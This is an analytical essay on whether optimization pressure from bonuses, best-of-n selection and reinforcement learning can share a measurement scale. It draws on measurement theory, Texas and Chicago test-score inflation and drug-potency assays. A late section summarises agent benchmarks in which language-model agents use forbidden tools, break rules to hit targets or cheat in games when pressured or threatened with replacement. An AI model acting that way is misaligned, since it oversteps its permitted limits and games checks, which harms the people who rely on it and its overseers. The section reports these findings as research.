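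### Scale types

Psychologists needed a theory of scales because they assign numbers to things, such as loudness, that have no obvious unit. In 1946, S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, for which inches and centimetres are equally legitimate. Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that don't depend on which legitimate scale they choose.

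| Scale | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swapping one label for another | Branch numbers |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | A ranking of salespeople |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, money |

A claim about measurements is meaningful only if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth unchanged. For example, it is meaningful to call 20°C warmer than 10°C, but not twice as warm, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F.

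The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that knowing the permitted changes also restricts the laws that can connect two quantities. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (2020) summarizes his argument. Suppose x and y are on ratio scales and a law y = u(x) contains no other quantity with a unit. Multiplying x by k can then only change the unit of y, so

u(kx) = D(k) u(x)

for some function D. The only well-behaved solutions are power laws, u(x) = cxᵇ.

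A power law never rises and then falls, so if pressure is on a ratio scale, any law in which the true goal does so must contain a constant that has a unit. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, that constant is α/(2β), the location of the peak, which has the same unit as d.

Falmagne and Narens (1983) describe how the permitted changes, the form of an equation and its invariance constrain one another, so knowing a lot about one can narrow down the others. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, derive laws as precise as the Pythagorean theorem by adding fairly weak conditions to a requirement of meaningfulness. However, these derivations start from a known scale, which optimization pressure lacks.

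The main criticism of the rule is that it is incomplete until somebody decides which changes to permit. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) discusses the same gap in the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of an objective fact as one that survives all admissible transformations. Someone who believes that K is pressure will permit only a change of unit, such as nats to bits. Someone who thinks that K and its square root d are equally good measures of pressure will also permit squaring, and so will count fewer claims as meaningful.

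According to Nozick, scientists cannot know in advance which transformations are permitted. They work out the transformations and the objective facts together, revising each in light of the other. For example, the zero of the Celsius temperature scale is arbitrary, but thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero, which made "twice as hot" meaningful.

For optimization pressure, this process has hardly begun. In Gao and colleagues' work, models of two sizes peaked at almost the same K, which suggests that K captures something real. But models that peak at the same K also peak at the same d, so the result can't show whether K or d has the right spacing. We get the spacing for length by laying rods end to end. Pressure has two candidates for an equivalent operation, and they imply different spacings. K adds up over independent decisions, while Gao and colleagues' calculation for repeated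 retraining assumes that d adds up over rounds.

Some researchers reject Stevens's restrictions on which statistics to use, because the arithmetic of an average is correct whatever the numbers stand for. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) note that the choice of statistics has caused much controversy, and treat it as a related but different issue. For optimization pressure, the distinction means that anyone may fit a quadratic to gold scores plotted against d, but the fit doesn't imply that the true goal is a quadratic function of pressure.

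### One curve on three axes

The illustrative curve R = d − 0.25d² shows how much depends on the axis.

| | d | K (nats) | n | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising | 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Peak | 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| Falling | 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| Back to the baseline | 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The curve is a symmetric arch when plotted against d. Plotted against K, it rises steeply over 4 nats and then falls more gradually over 12. Plotted against n, it peaks after 146 extra answers and returns to zero after about 24 million more, so on a page-wide plot the whole rise would be narrower than a printed line.

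The axis also determines whether the damage speeds up or slows down. The first unit of d beyond the peak lowers R by 0.25 and the second lowers it by 0.75, so the decline accelerates. Measured in answers drawn, the first 0.25 takes about 22,000 extra draws and the next 0.75 takes 24 million, so the decline slows, with the average harm per draw more than 300 times smaller in the second stretch. A manager who sees this curve plotted against d may expect harm to accelerate, and would then be more cautious than one who sees it plotted against draws and expects harm to tail off.

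All three axes give the same peak height and put the five rows in the same order.

### Which claims survive

A monotone rescaling, which keeps the order of the points on an axis but not their spacing, can remove the difference between Gao and colleagues' two formulas. With α = β = 1, their reinforcement-learning formula is R = x(1 − ln x), with x in place of d. It starts at zero and peaks at a height of 1, as the other formula does with suitable coefficients.

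| R | Position on the quadratic curve | Position on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75, rising | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75, falling | 3 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.72 |

Relabelling 1 as 0.38, 2 as 1, and so on for every point in between turns the quadratic exactly into the logarithmic curve. Relabelling also works for any two curves that rise smoothly from the baseline to the same peak and then fall without limit.

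Gao and colleagues plotted both methods against the same K, so their finding that the gold score depends on K differently in each method is still meaningful. The finding doesn't show whether the score depends on pressure differently in each method, because they also concluded that a nat does not represent the same amount of optimization in both.

The next table shows which claims about the illustrative curve still hold when the pressure axis is known only up to a given kind of change. "Up to a power" means that pressure can be raised to any positive power and its unit can change, which covers switching between d and K. "Up to a linear change" means that the unit and the zero point can change.

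| Claim | Order only | Up to a power | Up to a linear change | Up to a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal rises, then falls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The peak height is 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Returns diminish from the start | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fall takes as long as the rise | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The curve is quadratic and not logarithmic | No | In principle | Yes | Yes |
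| The early gain is proportional to pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| The true goal is back at its baseline at twice the peak pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
| The peak is at a pressure of 2 | No | No | No | No |

Whether an incentive shows diminishing returns depends on the spacing of the pay axis. In DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment, raising pay from 0.1 cents to 1 cent per 100 points added 146 points, and raising it from 1 cent to 10 cents added another 146. The gain per additional cent fell steeply, while the gain per tenfold increase in pay stayed constant.

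If the axis is known only up to a power, quadratic and logarithmic curves can be told apart in theory but hardly in practice. With x = (d/2)^1.39, the two curves in the earlier table differ by less than 0.02 from d = 0.5 to d = 3. Only results near the start or well past the peak would distinguish them, and few organizations would have results from that far past the peak. Both formulas fitted Rafailov and colleagues' results about equally well, as one would expect from curves this similar.

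An exponent depends even more on the choice of axis. The early gain is proportional to d and to the square root of K, so its exponent is 1 on the d axis and one-half on the K axis. The ratio of two exponents on the same axis stays the same when the axis variable is raised to a power, for the same reason that the ratio of two elasticities does.

The location of a peak needs a unit, since 10 nats equal 14.4 bits. If two curves share an axis, the order of their peaks doesn't depend on the unit. A model that peaks at a lower K than another also peaks at a lower d. A bank and a language model don't share an axis, so even the claim that the bank peaks earlier is meaningless until somebody relates their axes.

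Narens and Luce (1986) report in *Measurement* that scales onto the real numbers that are rich in symmetries without being too redundant come in only three types: ratio scales, interval scales and a type in between. A scale known only by its order is too redundant to qualify, because fixing any number of points still leaves the rest free to move. A scale known up to a power qualifies, because taking logarithms turns it into an interval scale. A scale of pressure could therefore meet these conditions and still not support most of the claims in the table. A ratio scale would support seven of the eight, an interval scale five, and a scale known up to a power only two, plus a third in principle. So far, bonuses and training steps have given us only an order within each setting.

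### The vertical axis needs the same test

Reward scores have an arbitrary zero and, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, an arbitrary unit. The proxies were trained on gold-model labels that showed which of two answers was better but not by how much, so the researchers rescaled the proxy scores afterwards to match the gold model's confidence on held-out comparisons. It is meaningful to say that reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n, but a claim that its peak was 20% higher would depend on putting zero at the baseline's average.

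Rescaling an average can't remove a peak, but rescaling each answer's score before averaging can. Suppose every answer scores 4 before training, and after training 60% score 9 and 40% score 0. The average rises from 4 to 5.4. If another evaluator reports the square roots of the same scores, the average falls from 2 to 1.8. So when only the order of answers is certain, "the true goal has improved" is not a meaningful claim about averages, though it would be about medians, which rise under both evaluators.

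Win rates like those Rafailov and colleagues report also avoid the problem. They require only that outputs be ranked by quality, so their rise and fall would stay the same under any rescaling of quality that preserves the ranking.

School pass rates also use only the order of scores, but they depend on where the pass mark is. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, avoid pass rates because passing may be harder on one test than on another, and because a pass rate misses changes among pupils far above or below the mark. They report gains in standard deviations, which they call a common metric across tests. This gives two tests a shared unit, but only for pupils whose scores vary by comparable amounts.

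### Leaving pressure out of the plot

One way to compare curves without a common scale is to plot the true goal against the proxy. Each level of pressure produces one point, with the proxy score on the horizontal axis and the true goal on the vertical axis. The plot is the same whether the analyst measures pressure by n, K or the number of steps, because pressure is not on either axis.

Gao and colleagues drew this plot for both of their methods, and the curves looked more alike than when plotted against K. They could also use it to rule out the explanation that the true goal is normally distributed and the proxy adds only independent normal noise. In that case, the true goal would have to keep rising with the proxy. Their curves turned down, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind. This conclusion needs no assumption about how to measure pressure.

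The plot also suits methods with no obvious measure of pressure. Some models take a requested score as input and generate an answer meant to earn it. Gao and colleagues suggest checking the model's gold score at each requested proxy score. A requested score resembles a sales quota, so a firm with several quotas could make a similar plot.

### High-stakes and low-stakes tests

The nearest equivalent in organizations is testing in US schools. A test with consequences is the proxy, and a test of similar skills without consequences roughly measures the true goal. However, pupils take two different tests on different days, whereas the gold reward model scores the same answers as the proxy. A difference in gains between the two tests can therefore also come from their content or from how hard pupils tried.

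Klein and colleagues compared state and national test results in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test to graduate and its scores affected teachers' evaluations. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13, or 42% as much, on the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, up to 0.49, but students of colour together gained only 0.15 on the national one.

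Even that figure may be generous, because reading scores rose across the country. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 more than those nationally, and students of colour gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test, clearly beating the national trend, but their gains on the state test were still much larger. The mathematics comparison is weaker than the reading one because the national results cover 1992 to 1996 and the state results cover 1994 to 1998.

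Klein and colleagues also found that the gap between white and Black pupils narrowed substantially on the state test and widened slightly on the national one. This evidence is more sensitive to the scale than the gains are, because a change in a gap compares two differences and so depends on the spacing of scores. A test that is too easy squeezes together the scores at the top. In a separate sample of 20 Texas schools, 7% of pupils answered at least 95% of the state's reading questions correctly. They accept that this could have narrowed the gap artificially. Squeezing the top scores together would also have hidden some of the gains on the state test, which strengthens their main finding.

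In those 20 schools, average scores on the state test barely correlated with average scores on other tests (−0.07 to 0.21). Lorence disputes this in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, using data on all eligible pupils in Texas public schools. He finds moderate to high correlations with another standardized test, for individual pupils and for schools. His sample is far better, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from theirs. But a high correlation at one time doesn't rule out inflated gains, because inflating every school's score equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

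*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) studies Chicago, which attached consequences to an existing test in 1996–97. Pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score to move up, and schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national reading norms went on probation. By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading. Compared with other cities, the gains were 0.35 and 0.25. Scores on the state's low-stakes test did not jump comparably, and Jacob's estimates for that test were slightly negative after adjusting for earlier trends.

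On a plot of true goal against proxy, Chicago's line would be flat or slope slightly downwards if the plot shows departures from trend, but would slope upwards if it shows raw scores, because raw scores on the low-stakes test kept rising. This choice doesn't arise in an experiment with a reward model, because the baseline model doesn't improve unless someone trains it.

The steepness of Chicago's line has no clear meaning either, because Jacob measured the high-stakes gains in standard deviations of pupils' scores and the low-stakes gains in standard deviations of school averages. In Klein and colleagues' 20 schools, for example, the state mathematics test had a standard deviation of 13.6 points among pupils and 3.8 among schools, so a gain of 0.3 pupil-level standard deviations would equal 1.1 school-level ones. Changing the units would alter any ratio of the two gains but not the direction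 of Chicago's line.

Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests why the two tests diverged. Accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics questions and 1.7 points on more complex ones, and the high-stakes test emphasized basic skills more. In reading, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 points on the last fifth, which suggests that pupils kept trying for longer. Cheating, which Jacob and Levitt studied in the same schools, explained very little. Some of the gap between the tests may therefore reflect effort rather than gaming.

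The low-stakes test was also an unstable baseline, because its importance had changed. According to Jacob, people in Chicago had seen it as the important test before 1995, because newspapers used its results to compare schools. Some pressure may have shifted from it to the high-stakes test, and that alone could have slowed the growth in its scores.

One comparison, among Chicago schools, requires only ranking the schools by how much pressure they faced. The lowest-scoring schools faced the greatest risk of probation. They gained more on the high-stakes test than high-scoring schools did, and their low-stakes scores did not change significantly. At the top schools, low-stakes scores fell by about 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.13 in mathematics. The schools under more pressure therefore did better on both tests, the opposite of what overoptimization would produce, although schools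 at the top and bottom differ in many other ways.

The difference between high-stakes and low-stakes gains also appears outside Texas and Chicago. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

### What the plot leaves out

School data usually provide only a starting point and one later point, which are too few to show a curve's shape. A straight line with a slope of 0.42 fits the Texas reading gains for white pupils. So does R = P − 1.87P², where P is the gain on the state test, but that curve peaks at a gain of 0.27 and is falling at the observed gain of 0.31. Further pressure would keep helping if the line is right, but would already be doing harm if the curve is right. Gao and colleagues could see the downturn because they measured the gold score at many levels of pressure.

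Even a complete plot doesn't show how much pressure produced each point. A bank could learn that profit falls once branches open more than a certain number of accounts, without learning what bonus would lead them to open that many. Changes that don't affect the proxy, such as replacing genuine accounts with fake ones, are also hard to see. They move the point straight down, which an analyst fitting a smooth line may treat as noise.

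The plot also moves part of the scale problem to the proxy axis. Account totals and reward scores have no common unit, so comparing where two curves peak still requires a convention, such as measuring both proxies in baseline standard deviations. Showing that the true goal falls while the proxy rises doesn't require such a convention.

### Is shape enough?

A strict follower of Stevens and Luce could argue that comparing functional forms without a common scale is meaningless, because the formula depends on the choice of axis as much as on the system. The relabelled curves support this argument for bonuses and trained models. If a firm's profits follow a quadratic in dollars, that doesn't show that the firm behaves like best-of-n, and its β can't be compared with a model's because the two are in unrelated units.

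A formula on an arbitrary axis can still be useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues would have made the same successful forecast for best-of-n if they had rewritten their formula in terms of n. A firm could fit its own formula to past bonuses and use it to predict the effect of the next one. The formula is useful there because the axis stays the same, which is no longer true when someone applies it to another setting.

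Unit-free ratios still depend on the choice of axis, which is a problem for the opposite view that qualitative shape and such ratios are enough. The most natural ratio expresses pressure as a multiple of the pressure at the peak. Luce's argument supports this ratio, since a curve that turns down must contain a constant of this kind. But its values change with the axis. The illustrative curve has a height of 0.75 at two points, which are at 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak pressure on the d axis, 0.25 and 2.25 times on the K axis, and 0.04 and 150 times on the n axis. It is also impossible to calculate the ratio for an organization that has not yet reached its peak.

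Shape alone is weak evidence that a school and a language model work in the same way. Crop yields also rise and then fall as a farmer adds fertilizer, even though the farmer isn't gaming a proxy. Showing what people are doing to raise the score requires other evidence, such as Jacob's results for individual test questions.

Knowing whether the true goal is improving or getting worse is often enough to decide when to stop, as in early stopping. But a bank whose profit falls each time it raises its account target would still have to find by trial how far to lower it.

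## How could a proposed common scale be tested?

One can easily make a conversion table between bonuses and best-of-n by matching their effects on average scores. If reward scores are normally distributed, a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points in DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment (a gain of 0.70 baseline standard deviations) falls between best-of-2 and best-of-3, and a bonus of 10 cents (a gain of 0.90) falls between best-of-3 and best-of-4.

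Anyone can match two rising curves this way wherever their heights overlap. A farmer could add a column for fertilizer by measuring crop yields in standard deviations. Because the method works for any such curves, the table is no evidence that piece rates, draws and fertilizer share a scale. To count as evidence, it would have to predict results that weren't used to build it.

### How drug testers compare doses

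Pharmacologists have a test for this. To measure the strength of a new batch of a drug, they give rising doses of the batch and of a reference standard to animals or cells, and compare the responses. If the batch is simply ρ times as strong as the standard, then at every dose x

response to batch(x) = response to standard(ρx).

If any dose x of a test batch has the same effect as a dose ρx of the standard, the batch has a single relative potency, ρ. Since log(ρx) = log x + log ρ, the two dose-response curves then have the same shape on a log-dose axis and are shifted horizontally by log ρ. If the horizontal gap changes with dose, no single number describes the batch's strength. *A New Model to Calibrate a Reference Standard for Bovine Tuberculin* applies this parallelism test, following the statistician David Finney, to a substance used in tuberculosis skin tests. The analysis checks whether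 the diameter of the skin reaction in guinea pigs rises equally fast with log concentration for both preparations.

Many responses follow an S-shaped curve, which *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* (a cancer drug) writes in a form equivalent to

y = α − δ / (1 + (x/γ)^β).

Here α is the top of the curve, δ its height, β its steepness and γ the dose that produces half the effect. Two samples pass if they have the same α, β and δ. The ratio of their γ values then gives the relative potency.

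Measured curves never match exactly, so researchers need a tolerance. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, a paper on a vaccine ingredient, describes two ways to set one. The developers first accepted curves as matching if a statistical test found no significant difference and the ratio of slopes was between 0.8 and 1.25. Such a test can miss a difference when there are too few data, so they later required the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope ratio to lie between 0.67 and 1.50, which makes noisy data count against a match.

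*The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* covers 26 laboratories, which tested the same material under two codes. Its tolerances allow about as much difference as such duplicates usually show. In *Testing S. sonnei GMMA with and without Aluminium Salt-Based Adjuvants*, a vaccine study in mice, the researchers made no comparison if the lines were not straight and parallel.

### Fitting on the proxy and predicting the true goal

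The doses in a drug test are all amounts of material, but a bonus is measured in dollars and a displacement in nats, so we need theory to choose which power of K to treat as the dose. In the contract model with a constant price per nat, d (the square root of K) rises in proportion to the bonus, so the curves should be parallel when one is plotted against log bonus and the other against log d.

Suppose the staff of two offices and a language model all answer the same customer enquiries. An automatic grader's score is the proxy, and experts score the answers on the true goal without knowing who wrote them. For the model, the proxy gain is d and the true gain is d − 0.25d². Gains are in baseline standard deviations, and all figures are invented.

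| Bonus | Proxy gain, both offices | Matching d | Predicted true gain | True gain, office A | True gain, office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| $100 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| $200 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The proxy gains fix the conversion at $100 per unit of d, so $100 corresponds to 1 nat and $200 to 4. With no parameters left to adjust, the model's curve predicts how the bonus affects customers, and the prediction is within 0.03 for office A. The model also predicts that a $300 bonus would raise the proxy gain to 3.0 and reduce the true gain to 0.75, which the firm could check.

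The conversion fails for office B, where a $200 bonus produced less than a third of the predicted true gain. The staff there may have been under the same pressure as the model but known tricks that it hadn't learned. Either way, the manager can't use the model's curve to decide when to stop raising the bonus.

Suppose instead that the same three proxy gains had required bonuses of $50, $150 and $600. A table could still pair each bonus with a value of d, but the bonus per unit of d would rise from $100 to $300, and the curves would not be parallel. The typing experiment resembles this case, since raising the piece rate from 1 cent to 10 cents increased the gain only from 0.70 to 0.90. A researcher could drop the single conversion factor and keep the table, but the test would then show only whether staff and model follow the same curve when the true goal is plotted against the proxy.

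### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues' experiments allow an easier test, because both methods used the same proxies and the same gold reward model. In idealized versions of their two formulas, both with a peak gold score of 1, best-of-n needs 2.6 times the d of reinforcement learning to reach a score of 0.75 on the way up. It needs 2.0 times as much at the peak, 1.7 times at 0.75 on the way down, and 1.5 times when the score is back at its baseline. These sizes depend on the constants in the formulas, but no choice of constants makes the factor the same at all four points, so the two methods have no single relative potency.

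How much the failure matters depends on the tolerance. Raising d to the power 1.39 brings the two idealized curves within 0.02 of each other over most of their range. On a log axis, that power is the ratio of the curves' slopes. This ratio fails the vaccine developers' original rule, could pass their later one, and slightly exceeds the adalimumab study's limit of 1.38.

Strictly speaking, the looser test, which allows any conversion table, also fails, because the plots of gold score against proxy score look similar for the two methods but do not coincide. A table fitted on the proxy would overestimate the gold score of reinforcement learning early on and underestimate its peak. Nobody has set a tolerance for such gaps. Repeated runs of the same method with different random seeds could serve as the duplicates and provide one.

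### Building a scale from orderings

The parallelism test needs numerical scores for the true goal. Additive conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, needs only an ordering. It applies when two factors jointly affect an outcome. Here the factors would be the pressure and the quality of the proxy, and the outcome would be the loss, meaning how far the true gain falls short of the proxy gain. The hypothesis is that

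loss = F( f(pressure) + g(proxy) ),

where F is any increasing function. Nobody has to know f, g or F in advance. If the ordering of the losses meets certain conditions, then suitable f and g exist, and they measure pressure and proxy quality on interval scales with a shared unit.

One condition is independence, which requires a larger bonus to cause a larger loss with every proxy, and a worse proxy to cause a larger loss at every bonus. Another is double cancellation. This invented table ranks the losses from 1 (smallest) to 9 (largest).

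| Bonus | Good proxy | Fair proxy | Poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| $200 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| $400 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The loss at $100 with the fair proxy (3) exceeds the loss at $200 with the good proxy (2), so moving from the good proxy to the fair one increases the loss more than moving from $100 to $200. The loss at $200 with the poor proxy (8) exceeds the loss at $400 with the fair proxy (7), so moving from fair to poor increases the loss more than moving from $200 to $400. Together, these two results imply that moving from good to poor increases the loss more than moving from $100 to $400. The loss at $100 with the poor proxy (6) should therefore exceed the loss at $400 with the good proxy (4), and it does.

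If the 4 and the 6 changed places, the ranks would still rise along every row and down every column, but no f and g could produce them. Passing a single check is weak evidence, because 36 of the 42 ways to fill a three-by-three table with ranks that rise in both directions pass. A convincing test would need many more levels, and repeated measurements to separate real violations from noise.

Equal losses determine the spacing of the scale. Suppose a $200 bonus with the good proxy causes the same loss as a $100 bonus with the fair one, and a $500 bonus with the good proxy causes the same loss as a $200 bonus with the fair one. Raising the bonus from $100 to $200 then offsets the switch from the fair proxy to the good one, and so does raising it from $200 to $500, so the two increases are equal steps of pressure.

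To test for a common scale, a researcher would add rows for best-of-4 and best-of-64 to the table of bonuses, keeping the same proxies as columns. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula gives some reason to think a common scale could work within a method. Its α is the same for every proxy, so the straight line αd is too. The gold score falls short of that line by βd log d, which is the product of a proxy term, β, and a pressure term, d log d. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum (for d above 1).

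The approach cannot use the true goal as the outcome, because more pressure raises it under a good proxy and may lower it under a poor one. The approach also has to exclude perfect proxies, which cause no loss at any pressure.

### The precedent of temperature

Scientists once had to build a temperature scale without an existing standard to check it against, as Chang (2004) recounts in *Inventing Temperature*. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each kept their own standard. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, gave makers a shared reference, but their thermometers still disagreed between those points. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already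 need a correct thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast explains as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

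Researchers could check measures of optimization pressure in the same way. KL divergence does fairly well across model sizes, since Gao and colleagues' two models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but it does badly across training methods.

The comparison with temperature is weak in two ways. First, two thermometers in the same bath come to the same temperature, so an experimenter can compare their readings without knowing what that temperature is. No equivalent procedure is available for a bank clerk and a language model, and giving both the same bonus or the same target does not guarantee equal pressure. Second, the three thermometers put those baths in the same order and differed only in the spacing between them, whereas KL and chi-squared divergence can rank two models differently by how far they have moved.

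### Graded pressure on language-model agents

Several recent experiments put language-model agents (models that act through software tools) under something like a performance target. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used the most levels of pressure. Each of its 5,874 tasks offers a safe tool, which always returns an error, and a forbidden one. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, such as a nearer deadline or a more senior sender. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% by the last level. GPT-4o had made 31% of its eventual misuses by level 1, 55% by level 5 and 78% by level 8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had made 74% by level 1.

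Failed attempts accumulate along these curves as pressure rises, because the levels come one after another in a single conversation while the safe tool keeps failing. An agent that gives in at level 8 may be responding to the message or to dozens of failed attempts. The misuse rate also can't fall, because it counts every task in which the agent has used the forbidden tool so far. A constant 3.5% chance at each of the twelve levels would produce the same overall rise from 18.6% to 46.9%. The jump at level 1 and the finding that many misuses came immediately after a message are better evidence that pressure matters. Testing each level on a fresh copy of the agent would remove the problem.

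Li, Fung and colleagues (2025, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*) used only two levels of pressure. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One version of the prompt demands the result, and the other only says what depends on it. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

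The demand raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate from 27.5% to 45.0%, but GPT-5.5's rate was lower with the demand (17.5%) than without it (25.0%). If this reversal is real, it violates independence, and not even an ordinal scale applies to every model. But the evidence for GPT-5.5 is thin, because the two versions led to different verdicts in only five scenarios. Four had a violation only without the demand, and one had a violation only with it.

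Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted detectable ways to cheat in text-based games. They told agents to win, that they would be rewarded or punished, or that they would be replaced if they failed. The wording made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under the stronger threats. Making the game harder, over five levels, increased cheating in most cases. Difficulty makes cheating relatively more attractive by making honest success less likely, although it is not itself an incentive.

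### Do models respond to offers of payment?

Promising models money in a prompt seems to have little effect on how well they work. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no significant effect of offering pay. Some tasks, such as adding three numbers, left no room for improvement, but on others the models were right less than 40% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tied success at writing tasks to outcomes that a model prefers, such as more lives saved. Blind judges compared the results, and the preferred outcomes did not work as incentives.

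Incentives built into the rules of a task work better than verbal ones. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that verbal incentives, such as telling a model that someone is grading it, appeared to have no effect, while penalties in the payoffs changed behaviour. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to the incentive was about twice as steep as Claude Opus 4.7's.

Stated payoffs may not work as amounts for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by a constant. In game theory this should make no difference, but it changed how often models cooperated, often in opposite directions. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), larger stakes made the choices of one model, Qwen, less consistent. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offers models payments from €0.10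 to €1,000 for putting up with an inconvenience. That range is wide enough to plot a curve, but small changes to the prompt, especially its language, substantially altered the models' decisions.

| Experiment | What varies | Levels | Enough for a curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Pressure messages | 13, including none | Yes, but pressure rises together with time and failures |
| *Cash or Comfort?* | Payment offered | €0.10 to €1,000 | Yes, but for acceptance of an offer, not work |
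| Roth and colleagues | Difficulty of the game | 5 | Roughly, but difficulty is not an incentive |
| *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* | Size of the stakes | Original, ×10, ×100, ×1,000 | Roughly, but for consistency of choices |
| Roth and colleagues | Threats in the prompt | 3 | No |
| Li and colleagues | Wording of the target | 2 | No |
| Belotti and colleagues | Pay offered or not | 2 | No |

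None of these experiments both gives people and models the same graded incentive and scores the true goal separately. They also put the incentive in a prompt or in the task's rules, while the pressure in Gao and colleagues' work comes from training or selection.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

An inexpensive first experiment could test people alone, without a model. An unpaid group writes answers to customer enquiries, and the researcher keeps the best of every four by proxy score. Another group earns a bonus large enough to raise its average proxy score by the same amount as this selection does. Experts then score both sets of answers blind. Best-of-4 selection is the same operation on people's answers as on a model's, so it can be used to compare people and models without a conversion. If the bonus produces worse answers than selection at the same proxy score, then a bonus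 and best-of-n are not interchangeable even among people, and a conversion from dollars to a model's n is unlikely to work.

In the full experiment, researchers would give people and a language model the same enquiries and the same proxy. They would randomly assign people to six or more rates of pay per proxy point, apply best-of-n to the model with n from 1 to 1,000, and train copies of the model with reinforcement learning, stopping at several values of d. They would repeat everything with at least three proxies of different accuracy. They would then fit the conversion from pay to d using the scores from one proxy, and use it without refitting to predict performance on the true goal under all the proxies. The same data would fill a conjoint table, with pay rates and training settings as rows and proxies as columns.

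People need practice rounds with feedback, and the same number at every rate of pay, or the effect of learning the proxy's weaknesses will mix with the effect of the money. The researchers must also keep data from participants who cheat, which DellaVigna and Pope had good reason to exclude. They also need to supervise participants, because a well-paid online worker has a strong incentive to hand the job to a language model. If workers did this, the human half of the experiment would measure a model too. Belotti and colleagues found that the best models answered 82.5% of their questions correctly at a fraction of what a person would earn.

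The researchers should set the tolerance in advance by splitting people who receive the same pay into random halves and measuring how much the halves differ. With 550 people in each pay group, as in the typing experiment, the standard error of a gain is about 0.06 standard deviations. That is precise enough to tell office A from office B at $100, where the true gains were 0.78 and 0.55.

If the conversion from one proxy predicted the true goal under the others, it would be the first real evidence for a common scale on that task. If it needed refitting for every proxy, there would be no general exchange rate between dollars and nats. A conversion that passed would still have to work on a second task, because the effect of pay can change greatly between tasks, as it did when DellaVigna and Pope's workers switched from typing to coding conscription cards.
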